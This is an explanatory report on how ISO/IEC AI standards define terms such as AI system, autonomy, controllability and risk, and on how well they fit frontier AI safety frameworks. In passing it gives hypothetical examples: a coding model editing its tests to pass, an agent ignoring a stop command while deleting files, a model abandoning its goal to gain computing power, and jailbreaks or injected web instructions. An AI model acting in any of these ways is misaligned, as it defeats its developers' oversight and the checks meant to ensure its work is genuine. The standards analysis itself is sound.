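# ISO/IEC AI standards as a shared vocabulary for frontier AI risk

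## How the ISO/IEC AI standards are made and how they fit together

ISO/IEC AI standards are published agreements on how to describe, build and manage artificial intelligence. National standards organizations negotiate them through two international bodies in Geneva, ISO and IEC, and following them is voluntary. Three of them deal directly with the vocabulary and methods of AI risk. ISO/IEC 22989 (July 2022) defines terms, ISO/IEC 23894 (February 2023) gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) sets requirements for how an organization runs its AI work.

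Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which may have capabilities dangerous to public safety. The companies that build these models have written documents about severe risks, each in its own terms, so a regulator or outside tester who reads several of them has to translate. The ISO/IEC terms are an obvious candidate for a common language because they already exist and dozens of countries had a say in them.

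### The two bodies and their AI committee

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental standards body founded in 1947. It has members from more than 170 countries, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, develops standards for electrical and electronic technology. Each country takes part through a national body, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in Britain. Because computing concerns both organizations, they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. ISO and IEC took up the proposal for SC 42 in November 2017, and it first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

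*Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024) reports that SC 42 had 39 participating countries and 25 observers. Wael William Diab has chaired SC 42 from the start. A participating country, or P-member, must vote on every draft and contribute to meetings. An observer, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry.

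Companies cannot vote on ISO/IEC standards or hold formal liaison status. The current *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) reserves that status for not-for-profit organizations, which may comment but not vote. ISO's list of SC 42 liaisons includes the OECD, the European Commission and the Partnership on AI, but not the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large frontier developers. A developer's employees can still help write a standard if a national body appoints them to a working group, where experts act in a personal capacity.

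### From proposal to publication

A standard passes through six stages. Sometimes there is a preliminary stage before these, in which a committee studies a subject that is not yet mature enough to set a deadline for. The table follows the 2026 rules.

| Stage | Document | What moves the project on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, normally in a 12-week ballot, and at least five of them commit experts |
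| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts in the working group agree on a text |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the chair finds consensus |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies may vote, over six weeks, with no further technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | The central offices correct errors and publish within six weeks |

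ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with an interest in the standard, after a real attempt to reconcile conflicting arguments. This does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether a draft has reached consensus. Those who still oppose it have a right to be heard and to appeal, but they cannot veto the draft.

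In the later ballots, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by participating countries (P-members), and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions don't count, and neither does a "no" without technical comments. If all 39 P-members vote and nobody else does, 26 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but ten against would defeat the draft even with 29 in favour, because ten is more than a quarter of 39. A minority of countries can therefore block a text, which probably favours definitions broad enough that few delegations object to them. A broad term can cover risks its drafters never considered, but it may not distinguish one such risk from another.

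Developing a standard can take several years. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan in October 2020. The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. Under the 2026 rules, a project is cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though it can be extended once by up to a year.

A published standard can still change. Every standard now carries a "stability date", the year until which users can expect it to stay unchanged, and the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it before that date. A first edition gets at most five years, and each later confirmation can add up to twelve. Under the five-year limit, ISO/IEC 22989 would be due for review by 2027 and the other two standards by 2028. A committee can also act sooner. In 2024, Diab already listed an amendment to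 add generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989.

### What binds and what only helps

Some parts of a standard are more binding than others. The drafting rules, Part 2 of the ISO/IEC *Directives*, divide a document's contents into normative and informative elements. Normative elements give the scope or set out what the standard requires, recommends or permits. Informative elements only help the reader understand or use the document. In normative text, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet, and "should" marks a recommendation.

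ISO/IEC 23894 is a guidance document, so its provisions mostly use "should". Its three annexes, including the one that lists common sources of AI risk, are informative. An organization can follow the guidance closely and still have nothing to show an auditor. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an outside body can check an organization against them and issue a certificate.

Neither kind of document is law. The drafting rules state that a standard obliges nobody by itself. A statute or contract can make it binding by referring to it. The rules also prohibit requirements in definitions, so a developer could adopt every definition in ISO/IEC 22989 without committing to any test or safeguard. This makes a shared vocabulary easy to accept, but it also limits what anyone should infer from a company's acceptance of it.

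### How terms pass from one document to the next

The general language of risk comes from outside the AI committee. ISO 31000 is ISO's guideline on risk management for organizations of any type, and ISO Guide 73 is the matching vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the AI terms. Its stated scope covers use in writing other standards and "in support of communications among diverse, interested parties or stakeholders" (ISO/IEC, 2022).

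ISO/IEC 23894:2023, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*, uses both sets of terms. Clause 3, where a standard normally lists its definitions, takes them all from ISO 31000:2018, ISO/IEC 22989:2022 and Guide 73:2009. Because these references are dated, only the cited editions apply. Readers of ISO/IEC 23894 still have to use the 2009 text of Guide 73, even though ISO has replaced it with ISO 31073. Likewise, a new definition in a later edition of ISO/IEC 22989 would not apply to ISO/IEC 23894 until SC 42 updated the reference.

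ISO/IEC 23894 also takes its structure from ISO 31000. It has the same main clauses, on principles, framework and process, and adds AI-specific advice in places. For the principle that risk management should be "integrated" into all of an organization's activities, the entry reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". The standard does add advice on the principle that risk management should be "dynamic", because some AI systems keep changing after release, as do the laws and expectations around them.

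Under the process clause, an organization first defines the scope, the context and its risk criteria (the terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is). It then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks. The next step is risk treatment, the process of modifying a risk, which AI developers usually call mitigation or safeguards. The organization monitors and reports throughout.

Even within the ISO/IEC system that offers the shared vocabulary, "risk", a central term the AI standards inherited, has two meanings. ISO/IEC 23894 warns in a note that international standards define the word in significantly different ways. The ISO 31000 family uses it for deviations from an organization's objectives, good or bad, while some other standards, such as those on safety, use it only for negative outcomes. Diab said that SC 42 was running projects on both approaches and that its members also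 sat on a joint ISO/IEC task force on the concept of risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 also takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989, but it belongs to another family, the management system standards. ISO/IEC (2021) defined a management system as the interacting elements an organization uses to establish policies, objectives and the processes to achieve those objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore applies to organizations, such as companies, and a model cannot conform to it.

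### Who can read them

A shared vocabulary is useful only if people can look up its terms. In April 2023, nine months after ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) was published, SC 42 backed a request to make it free, and ISO now offers it as a free download on its site. Standards Australia also lists the 60-page document at $0.00, but the Estonian standards body charges €272.12 for the PDF.

Readers have to buy ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC keep online databases where anyone can look up a single definition, but readers must pay to see the list of risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894 or the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. A large developer can easily afford a few hundred euros, while the cost is harder on a small evaluation group or a journalist who wants to check whether a developer has used a term as the standard defines it. The copyright notice in ISO/IEC 23894 also forbids anyone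 to post any part of it online without written permission, so a company would have to ask before reprinting the list of risk sources in a public document.

### Safety frameworks and threat models

A frontier developer's safety framework is a published policy on which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model becomes too capable. The Frontier Model Forum dates the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen companies followed. ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23894 were therefore written before any safety framework existed, and ISO/IEC 42001 was in its final months of development when the first ones appeared.

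Each framework is based on threat models, which describe how a specific harm could come about, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and what the AI contributes. For example, an analyst might consider a person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon, map the steps from intention to the weapon's release, and identify where a model's help would make the difference. If that help is expert advice the person could not get elsewhere, the developer defines the level of ability a model would need to provide it (an example from Meta is "PhD level proficiency in biology") and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches this capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and holds back the model's release or further training until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

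When the Forum surveyed its members, they had broadly converged on three areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Their terminology varied more. Google used "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon used "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI used "Capability Thresholds". Readers can quickly learn to see past differences like these.

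The differences in what happens after a model crosses a threshold are harder to overlook. Meta classified models as moderate, high or critical risk according to the catastrophes they could enable in a given release. OpenAI asked whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Some developers measure risk against a fixed historical baseline, and others count only what their model adds to existing dangers. Giving these tests a common name would hide their differences. ISO's drafting rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" from requirements as subjective, so an ISO editor would probably object to OpenAI's wording.

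Shared terms would probably be most useful when people have to make comparisons. An evaluator who tests models from four companies could describe a result once instead of in each company's terms. Developers could warn each other about a newly found danger without first having to check that they mean the same thing by it. Regulators may gain the most, because a law can cite a standard's definition instead of including its own. The Forum suggested that harmonized practices might help settle the dispute over baselines. But frameworks change fast, so a vocabulary fixed too early could tie developers to distinctions that no longer matter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all moved to second-generation versions of their frameworks within about two years, less time than SC 42 needed to take ISO/IEC 42001 from project plan to publication.

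How well the ISO/IEC terms can serve as a shared vocabulary for frontier AI risk depends on whether they cover catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties, and whether frontier developers use them. The best evidence of coverage is the wording of the standards and the results of applying it to published risk scenarios, though this can't show whether anyone finds the terms useful. The best evidence of use is the developers' own documents, which can show whether a company only names a standard, uses its terms as defined, or organizes its risk analysis by the standard's steps. Scholarly comparisons of the standards with safety frameworks bear on both questions. Drafts of new standards are weaker evidence because ballots can still change them, but they indicate which gaps the standards bodies have noticed.

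## What ISO/IEC 22989 defines and what it leaves out

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is a glossary with explanations. Clause 3 defines terms in seven groups: general AI terms, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, natural language processing and computer vision. Later clauses explain the concepts in more detail and describe an AI system's life cycle from inception to retirement. The standard was published four months before ChatGPT was released, and its introduction states only that some AI systems "can rudimentarily simulate" abilities such as understanding and learning.

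Under ISO's drafting rules, a definition should be able to replace its term in a sentence. An easy way to test a shared vocabulary is therefore to replace a term with its ISO definition in a sentence someone might write about a dangerous model, and check whether the sentence still means what its writer meant.

The test can fail on the word "AI" itself. Clause 3.1.3 defines artificial intelligence as "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems", so after the swap, "AI could help someone build a weapon" becomes a claim about a field of research. The drafters intended this, and explain in the introduction that the standard defines AI only as a discipline. A writer who means the software has to write "AI system". SC 42 had used the word differently two years earlier. In its technical report *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020),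 AI is the "capability of an engineered system to acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills".

### AI systems, agents and goals

Clause 3.1.4 of ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A chatbot easily fits this definition. A model that runs commands on a computer also fits, because the list of outputs is open-ended and a note to the entry on prediction (3.1.27) mentions actions among the things an AI system can produce.

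The phrase "human-defined objectives" is more of a problem, because many accounts of severe AI risk involve a model that ends up pursuing something nobody asked for. For example, a developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model might learn to edit the tests. The developer wanted working code, but the model in effect pursues passed tests. It still counts as an AI system, because the definition requires only that people set objectives, not that the system achieve or even pursue them. But the definition doesn't cover the objective the model in effect pursues, and clause 3.1 has no term for the difference between the two objectives, which safety researchers call misalignment.

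The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, later adopted looser wording that defines an AI system by its "explicit or implicit objectives". An implicit objective can be one that nobody wrote down, so the model that edits its tests fits the Act's definition more easily than the ISO one.

The ISO entry for AI agent (3.1.1) is also looser, probably by accident. It defines an agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts "to achieve its goals", but doesn't specify whose goals these were originally. A model with a goal of its own therefore fits this definition better than it fits the definition of an AI system.

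The standard's definition of an AI agent is so open that it covers far too much. A thermostat arguably qualifies, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on to reach the setting. The systems that companies now sell as AI agents plan over many steps, use other software and can spend money or change files on a customer's behalf. The ISO definition does not include the features that make these systems risky, such as access to the internet or to a company's servers, so anyone writing a safety rule for them would need to add those features.

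The definition of "general AI" (3.1.14), for which the standard also accepts "AGI", is even easier to satisfy. A system qualifies if it handles "a broad range of tasks" with "a satisfactory level of performance". Today's leading models write code, translate contracts and explain tax rules, so they qualify on any ordinary reading. According to a note, people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. If a company has promised to introduce a safeguard before it builds AGI, it is already late under the main definition but may still have time under the stronger one. The standard records this ambiguity accurately, but two parties could both cite clause 3.1.14 and still disagree about whether the safeguard is due.

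Safety frameworks mostly avoid this problem by using capability thresholds. ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for capability. The nearest entry is "performance" (3.1.25), a "measurable result", which can differ widely from capability. If a model refuses every question on a virology test, its performance is a score of zero. Its capability is what it could do for someone who found a way around the refusals, retrained it on a few hundred examples or connected it to better tools. Evaluators of dangerous models spend much of their effort trying to bring measured performance closer to capability, so that a low score means the ability is absent. If they reported only performance in the ISO sense, readers could not tell whether a model lacked a dangerous ability or had only refused to show it.

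A framework's thresholds also apply to models, while most of the ISO definitions describe systems. The standard defines "model" (3.1.23) as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a system, process or other thing, which is broad enough to include a weather map. The 2022 edition has no narrower definition for general-purpose or generative models, although SC 42 planned an amendment on generative AI.

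### Autonomy and automation

ISO/IEC 22989 departs furthest from ordinary usage in its definition of autonomy. Clause 3.1.5 reserves the word for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that only functions "without human intervention" in specified conditions is automated, under clause 3.1.7.

In ISO terms, a coding agent that works overnight without supervision to fix a reported bug is automated, because it keeps the goal it started with. Most people in the industry would call it autonomous. To be autonomous in the ISO sense, it would have to be able to change that goal with nobody able to step in, for example by abandoning the bug to acquire more computing power.

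Product announcements include claims like "Our model can work autonomously for eight hours." Substituting the ISO definition of autonomy changes the claim to mean that the model can change its own purpose for eight hours without any oversight. A reader who relied on the standard would mistake an ordinary product claim for a report of an emergency.

The reverse mistake is worse because it is reassuring. A developer using the ISO definition could truthfully report that it deploys no autonomous systems while it runs thousands of unattended agents with access to its customers' files. A regulator who applied the same definition to warnings about "autonomous behaviour" would overlook ordinary unattended work, including work that could do serious damage, such as an automated cyberattack in which the system never departs from its operator's goal.

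Other definitions come closer to what people usually mean by autonomy. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian digitalization research institute bidt, points out that the ISO wording contradicts several of them. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous if it can reach a "predetermined goal" independently and adapt to the situation. The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, covers unmanned vehicles and describes a system that pursues goals assigned by its human operators. In both definitions, people choose the goal and the system works out how to reach it. bidt also asks how a machine's "own" goal could relate to the human reasons for building the machine. This question matters little for a delivery robot, because buyers want to choose its destinations themselves. It matters more for a frontier model, because its developers can't fully specify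 or check what training has taught it to pursue.

The strict definition has supporters too. The TAS Functionality Node's *Hasta la vista baby* summarizes a paper in which Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives argue that calling highly automated systems "autonomous" is misleading. Their example is the robot from the first two *Terminator* films. It adapts and makes decisions, but another agent sets its overall goals and limits, so they would hardly call it autonomous. This is essentially the ISO position. Its drawback is that a killer robot that faithfully follows its orders would count only as automated.

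ISO and IEC define autonomy in more than one way. Jonghong Jeon's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page for an SC 42 group that was mapping the committee's terms, lists three definitions. One is clause 3.1.5 of ISO/IEC 22989. Another, from TR 24028, describes an autonomous system as "governed by its own rules as the result of self-learning" and free of external control. The third, from TR 29119-11, a 2020 report on software testing, defines autonomy as the "ability of a system to work for sustained periods without human intervention". This definition describes the overnight coding agent almost exactly, and it is probably the ISO/IEC definition that a frontier developer would choose.

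There is also a gap between the standard's categories. The standard calls a system heteronomous (3.1.16) if it operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". An airbag is not autonomous, because it cannot choose a new purpose, but it deploys without anyone's approval, so it's hard to see what external constraint it is under at that moment. The AI Standards Hub, a British service that tracks AI standards, lists a description of SC 42's project on controllability in which heteronomous systems range from "no external control to direct control". That range includes the airbag and the overnight agent, but only if "under constraint" can mean no control at all.

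The EU AI Act also uses "autonomy" differently from ISO. The Act describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", while a nearly identical phrase in a note to ISO's definition of an AI system refers to levels of automation. ISO uses "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals, so a company that read the Act with that meaning would conclude that the law was written for such systems.

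Clause 3.1.5 could still be useful to people who study severe risks if they use it for a different purpose. Its definition depends on what a system can do, whether or not it has done it yet, so an evaluator can test whether a system meets it. A model that can abandon its assigned goal and prevent anyone from correcting it is close to what researchers fear when they talk about losing control of AI. The standard has a precise term for this capability, but most readers will misunderstand the term.

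### Control, controllability and robustness

The trustworthiness group of ISO/IEC 22989 has eighteen entries, and Jeon's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix* reproduces nearly all of them. The standard defines control (3.5.5) as a "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives". The committee took this wording from an IEC standard for electric motor drives, where it works well because a controller adjusts the current so that the motor reaches a set speed.

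The definition of control in clause 3.5.5 works less well for frontier AI, because it describes an action that a person can perform without success. If an operator repeatedly types "stop" while an agent carries on deleting files, the operator is still exercising control under the definition, because they are acting purposefully on a process to meet an objective. A definition of "loss of control" therefore can't just put "loss of" in front of clause 3.5.5, since the operator has lost something important but is still performing the action.

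Controllability (3.5.6) is a better starting point, and its loss is probably the closest the vocabulary comes to loss of control. The standard defines it as the property of an AI system that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning" (the matrix shows that SC 42 used the same wording in its draft on controllability). An agent that ignores the stop command is no longer controllable, at least through that channel. A model also loses controllability when someone copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a computer outside the developer's reach.

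The "external agent" in the definition of controllability can be anybody, including a thief who has stolen the model or a hacker who has hidden instructions in a web page that the model reads. Both can intervene in the model's functioning, so they make use of its controllability as much as the developer does. The definition doesn't specify who can intervene, who can't, or how reliably the intervention works when the system resists it or acts faster than a person can follow, all of which a safety framework needs to specify.

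SC 42 has since written a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Its catalogue entry describes uses such as designing control points, moving a system into a safe state, and handling cases where people must "reliably regain or share control". Regaining control is much closer to what frontier developers need to plan for, so a developer that wanted ISO language for a shutdown procedure would do better to start with TS 8200 than with clause 3.5.5.

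Risk managers also use "control" as a countable noun, for a measure that reduces risk. ISO/IEC TR 24028 does this when it refers to "possible controls (or mitigations)", even though its own clause 3.10 defines control as action on a process. It also defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control, with a cross-reference to clause 3.10. But in the information security standard that supplied this definition, "control" surely meant a safeguard, such as a password check. In a safety framework, "our controls failed" means that safeguards didn't work, which is different from "we lost control".

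*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, proposes a finer distinction than these, in which control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often detects them, repairs the damage or creates incentives to avoid a repeat. The distinction is important for catastrophic risk because detecting a pathogen after its release is a poor substitute for preventing the release. ISO/IEC 22989 uses "oversight" to define autonomy and heteronomy but doesn't define oversight itself. ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on the governance of AI published the same year, defines it as monitoring how an organization carries out its policies. That is a job for a board of directors and has little to do with an engineer watching a model's actions.

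Robustness (3.5.12) is the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system can do that in literally any circumstances, so users of the term have to decide which ones count. For severe risks, they also have to say what they mean by "performance", because a model can meet this definition while its safeguards fail. If a prompt gets a model past its refusals (a jailbreak) and the model then gives expert help with a pathogen, its performance has not dropped. An evaluator can still use the ISO term by treating the safeguard as the system and the share of dangerous requests it blocks as the performance. A report has to state this explicitly, because "the model is robust" could otherwise mean either that the model resists jailbreaks or that its biology answers are still expert after one.

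The same gap appears when a model in a situation unlike its training maintains its level of performance, measured as skill, but pursues the wrong goal. Reliability (3.5.9) handles this case better because it requires "consistent intended behaviour and results", and nobody intended this behaviour. Resilience (3.5.10) is a system's own ability to recover quickly after an incident, and an AI system that carries out a successful cyberattack on a power grid may have nothing to recover from.

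### Words without a definition

ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for several of the terms that matter most for catastrophic risk. Some of these terms have an entry in ISO/IEC TR 24028, the 2020 report on trustworthiness, but others have no entry in either document.

| Word | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Nearest defined term in 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No entry | 3.17: injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | None |
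| Hazard | No entry | 3.18: "potential source of harm" | None |
| Threat | No entry | 3.39: potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm systems, organizations or individuals | None |
| Safety | No entry, though a note names it as part of trustworthiness | 3.34: "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Trustworthiness (3.5.16) |
| Misuse | No entry | No entry, though it defines "intended use" (3.22) | None |
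| Dangerous capability | No entry | No entry | Performance (3.1.25) |
| Loss of control | No entry | No entry | Controllability (3.5.6) |
| Catastrophe | No entry | No entry | Risk (3.5.11) |

One defence of the omissions is that an AI vocabulary does not need to define harm, because ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide for writing safety standards, already does. TR 24028 reproduces Guide 51's definitions of harm, hazard and safety. Standards writers try not to define the same word twice because the definitions can differ, as the three definitions of autonomy do.

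The defence would be stronger if the AI standards referred readers to Guide 51. ISO/IEC 22989 has no normative references. ISO/IEC 23894 does not take its terms from Guide 51 or TR 24028, yet it advises organizations to talk to outside groups about "harms and benefits". It cites Guide 73, which defines "hazard" as a source of potential harm but does not define harm. A developer has to look beyond the documents ISO/IEC 23894 cites to find a definition of harm.

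The definitions in TR 24028 also have less authority than they appear to, because a technical report is informative and nobody has to follow it. Jeon's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, from about 2022, labels the report's definitions of harm, hazard, safety and threat as early working definitions that are "now deprecated". SC 42 was thus moving away from its only definition of harm without having put one in its main vocabulary.

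Still, the wording can cover many harms. Deaths from a pandemic are injury to people's health, however many people die, and a wrecked power grid is damage to property. Rigged elections, or a small group using AI to seize power, would be harder to fit unless people were hurt or property was damaged. ISO/IEC TR 24028 mentions a wider range of harms than its definition covers in a passage on the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. The passage includes harm to people's rights and freedoms, to "life of any kind", and to "a species or a community", and harm to a species is about as close as these documents come to mentioning human extinction.

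"Threat" raises a different problem. The report's list of security threats specific to AI includes poisoned training data, inputs crafted to fool a model, and model theft, all of which are things people do to an AI system. The threat models of frontier developers mostly concern dangers that an AI system poses to the world. Clause 3.39 is broad enough for both, since a "potential cause" could be a terrorist or the model itself. But the cause is only the first part of a developer's threat model, so a company that identified a threat in the ISO sense would still have to work out most of its threat model.

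Model stealing belongs to both, because it is an attack on the developer and may also be how a dangerous model reaches people who will remove its safeguards.

The missing entry for misuse is probably the most awkward gap. The usual worry about chemical and biological weapons is that someone who means harm will use a model that works as designed. None of the trustworthiness terms describes that situation, because the system may be robust, reliable, predictable and controllable throughout. TR 24028 comes close in a clause on the "misapplication" of AI systems that imitate human behaviour realistically. With "intended use" defined, a reader could infer that misuse is any other use, but this would put a customer who asks a tax chatbot for a poem in the same category as someone asking for help with a nerve agent.

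### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 22989 does define "risk", and this is its most consequential entry. Clause 3.5.11 repeats the ISO 31000 definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to its notes, objectives can be of many kinds, and people usually express risk in terms of risk sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. This objectives sense differs from the harm sense used in Guide 51 and product safety standards, where risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

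According to the note in clause 4 of ISO/IEC 23894, the difference between the two meanings of risk "can often cause confusion" for people trying to put a risk management process into practice. An earlier SC 42 report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, contains an example. Its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", comes from Guide 51 and relies on the harm sense. But the report's cross-reference for "risk" leads to its own clause 3.31, which has the objectives sense, so the definition, read literally, would classify a company as unsafe if it had an intolerable chance of missing its sales target.

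An example with invented figures shows how much the meanings can differ. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people and bankrupts the company. In the harm sense, multiplying the probability by the deaths gives one expected death a year. In the objectives sense, if the company's only objective is its own survival as a business, multiplying the probability by the company's value gives an expected loss of $10 million a year, or 0.01% of that value. The company might well earn more than that by launching the model a week earlier.

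The results are in different units, so they can't be compared directly, but they respond differently when the disaster gets worse. If the death toll rises from 10,000 to a million (again an invented number), the expected deaths rise from one a year to 100. The company's expected loss stays at $10 million, because it can only go bankrupt once. A safeguard that cost $6 million a year and halved the chance of disaster would prevent 50 expected deaths a year and save the company $5 million. A company that counted only its own ruin would turn it down, whatever the death toll.

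Including good outcomes can push the decision further in the same direction. The objectives sense of risk covers both gains and losses, so a manager might weigh the chance of a very profitable launch against the chance of ruin and report that the overall effect on objectives is favourable. The definition neither requires nor rules out this calculation. Under the harm sense, profits are not part of the risk, so someone has to argue separately that they justify it.

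The harm sense of risk has its own weakness when applied to catastrophes. Multiplying probability by severity gives one expected death a year both for a factory machine that reliably kills one worker every year and for a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of 10,000 deaths at once. Most people would regard the second as a different kind of problem, and the multiplication hides this. The definition requires only a "combination" of probability and severity, so a report can give the two numbers side by side, which is better practice for catastrophic risks.

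Defenders of the ISO 31000 approach can reasonably reply that the company in the example chose its objectives badly. The definition doesn't limit objectives to money or survival. If a company adopts "our models cause no mass casualties" as an objective, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is also a risk in the objectives sense, measured in deaths. The standards encourage this. ISO/IEC TR 24028 lists safety among the top-level objectives expected of an organization, alongside reputation, security and privacy, and fairness, and counts "human society at large" among the stakeholders. ISO/IEC 23894 refers to AI-related risks to "the organization, individuals and societies" and advises organizations to look at effects on safety, employment, the environment and human rights.

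The objectives-based sense of risk can cover catastrophic risk, but that doesn't show that any given company has used it that way. ISO/IEC 23894 leaves it to an organization's governing body to define its overall objectives and appetite for risk, so the board decides whether public safety is an objective and how much weight it gets against the others. Two developers with the same model and the same evidence could follow the guidance in good faith and report very different risks. This flexibility is useful for internal management, since a hospital and a game studio have different things to protect, but it is a serious defect in a shared vocabulary, because an outsider can't interpret "low risk" without knowing which objectives the company measured against. Developers already define risk differently, and adopting the ISO term would not remove that disagreement.

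The EU AI Act uses the harm sense of risk. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, almost word for word the Guide 51 definition. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act adds "systemic risk", which covers serious negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Under these definitions, the size of a risk to the public doesn't depend on which objectives a developer chooses.

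The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which advises the Commission on the technical standards that will support the EU AI Act, has found ISO/IEC 23894 a poor fit because it helps an organization manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act requires providers to manage risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer that already follows the ISO guidance could reuse much of the procedure, including the steps for identifying, analysing and treating risks. It would have to either replace the guidance's definition of risk or state in its objectives whose safety it is protecting and measure every risk against that.

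## The risk sources listed in ISO/IEC 23894

Once an organization has decided whose safety it is protecting, it can use the procedure set out in ISO/IEC 23894 to work out what could go wrong. The procedure relies on identifying risk sources, which are anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. For a cyclist, worn brakes and a wet road are both risk sources, and the two together are worse than either alone. Annex B of the standard lists seven sources that are common in AI work, and a frontier developer looking for ISO names for its dangers would probably start there.

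### From objectives to treatment

An organization that follows clause 6 first defines which systems and activities the process covers and the circumstances in which the organization works. It then sets its risk criteria, before assessing any risk. This order is sensible because a company that already knows the size of a risk will be tempted to set its limit just above it. Safety frameworks follow the same logic when they fix a capability threshold before anyone tests the model.

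Next, the organization takes an objective, such as keeping customers' data private, and looks for risk sources that could affect it. For each source, it describes an event that could follow and its consequences. This identification step takes up about three of the clause's nine pages, more than any other step. The organization then estimates how likely the event is and how bad the consequences would be, and compares the result with its criteria. If the risk is too high, it chooses a treatment, such as removing the source, adding a safeguard or giving up the project, and writes a plan for carrying it out.

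Management identifies, assesses and treats the risks, but the staff who identify them start from objectives that the governing body sets.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 23894 suggests objectives, Annex B suggests risk sources for the identification step, and Annex C gives an example of how the whole risk management process maps onto the life cycle of an AI system. All three annexes are informative, and the standard's introduction describes the objectives and sources only as "common", without claiming that they are complete.

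### The eleven objectives

The article *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* from ANSI, the US national body, lists the eleven headings of Annex A. Four concern people and their surroundings: safety, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. Another four describe the system: security, robustness, maintainability, and transparency and explainability. The other three are accountability, AI expertise, and the availability and quality of training and test data.

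The standard lists the objectives in alphabetical order, so safety's place near the end does not reflect its importance. Because the standard does not rank the objectives, it gives no guidance to a company that has to choose between a safer model and one that is easier to maintain.

People want some of the entries, such as safety and privacy, for their own sake, while others, such as AI expertise and good training data, are useful mainly for achieving something else. This blurs the boundary between objectives and risk sources. Annex A lists transparency and explainability as an objective, Annex B lists the lack of it as a risk source, and data quality appears in both annexes. Failing at one objective can therefore be a source of risk to another, as when a company with too few AI experts overlooks a security flaw.

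The eleven objectives leave out some of frontier developers' concerns, such as human control of the system. The "safety" objective covers everything from a warehouse robot bruising a worker to a disaster with mass casualties. A developer can add objectives or divide the existing ones, but it must define the distinctions itself.

### The seven risk sources

The details and several of the examples below come from Scribd's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 AI Risk Management*, an unofficial copy of most of Annex B. The seven headings match those in ANSI's article.

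Complexity of environment concerns the range of situations a system has to handle. A camera that checks bottles on a production line inspects the same few shapes under the same lamp, so its designers can prepare it for nearly everything it will encounter. Nobody can do this for a self-driving car, because it may encounter something as unusual as a mattress on a motorway. The annex treats the resulting uncertainty as a source of risk even if the designers have made no identifiable mistake.

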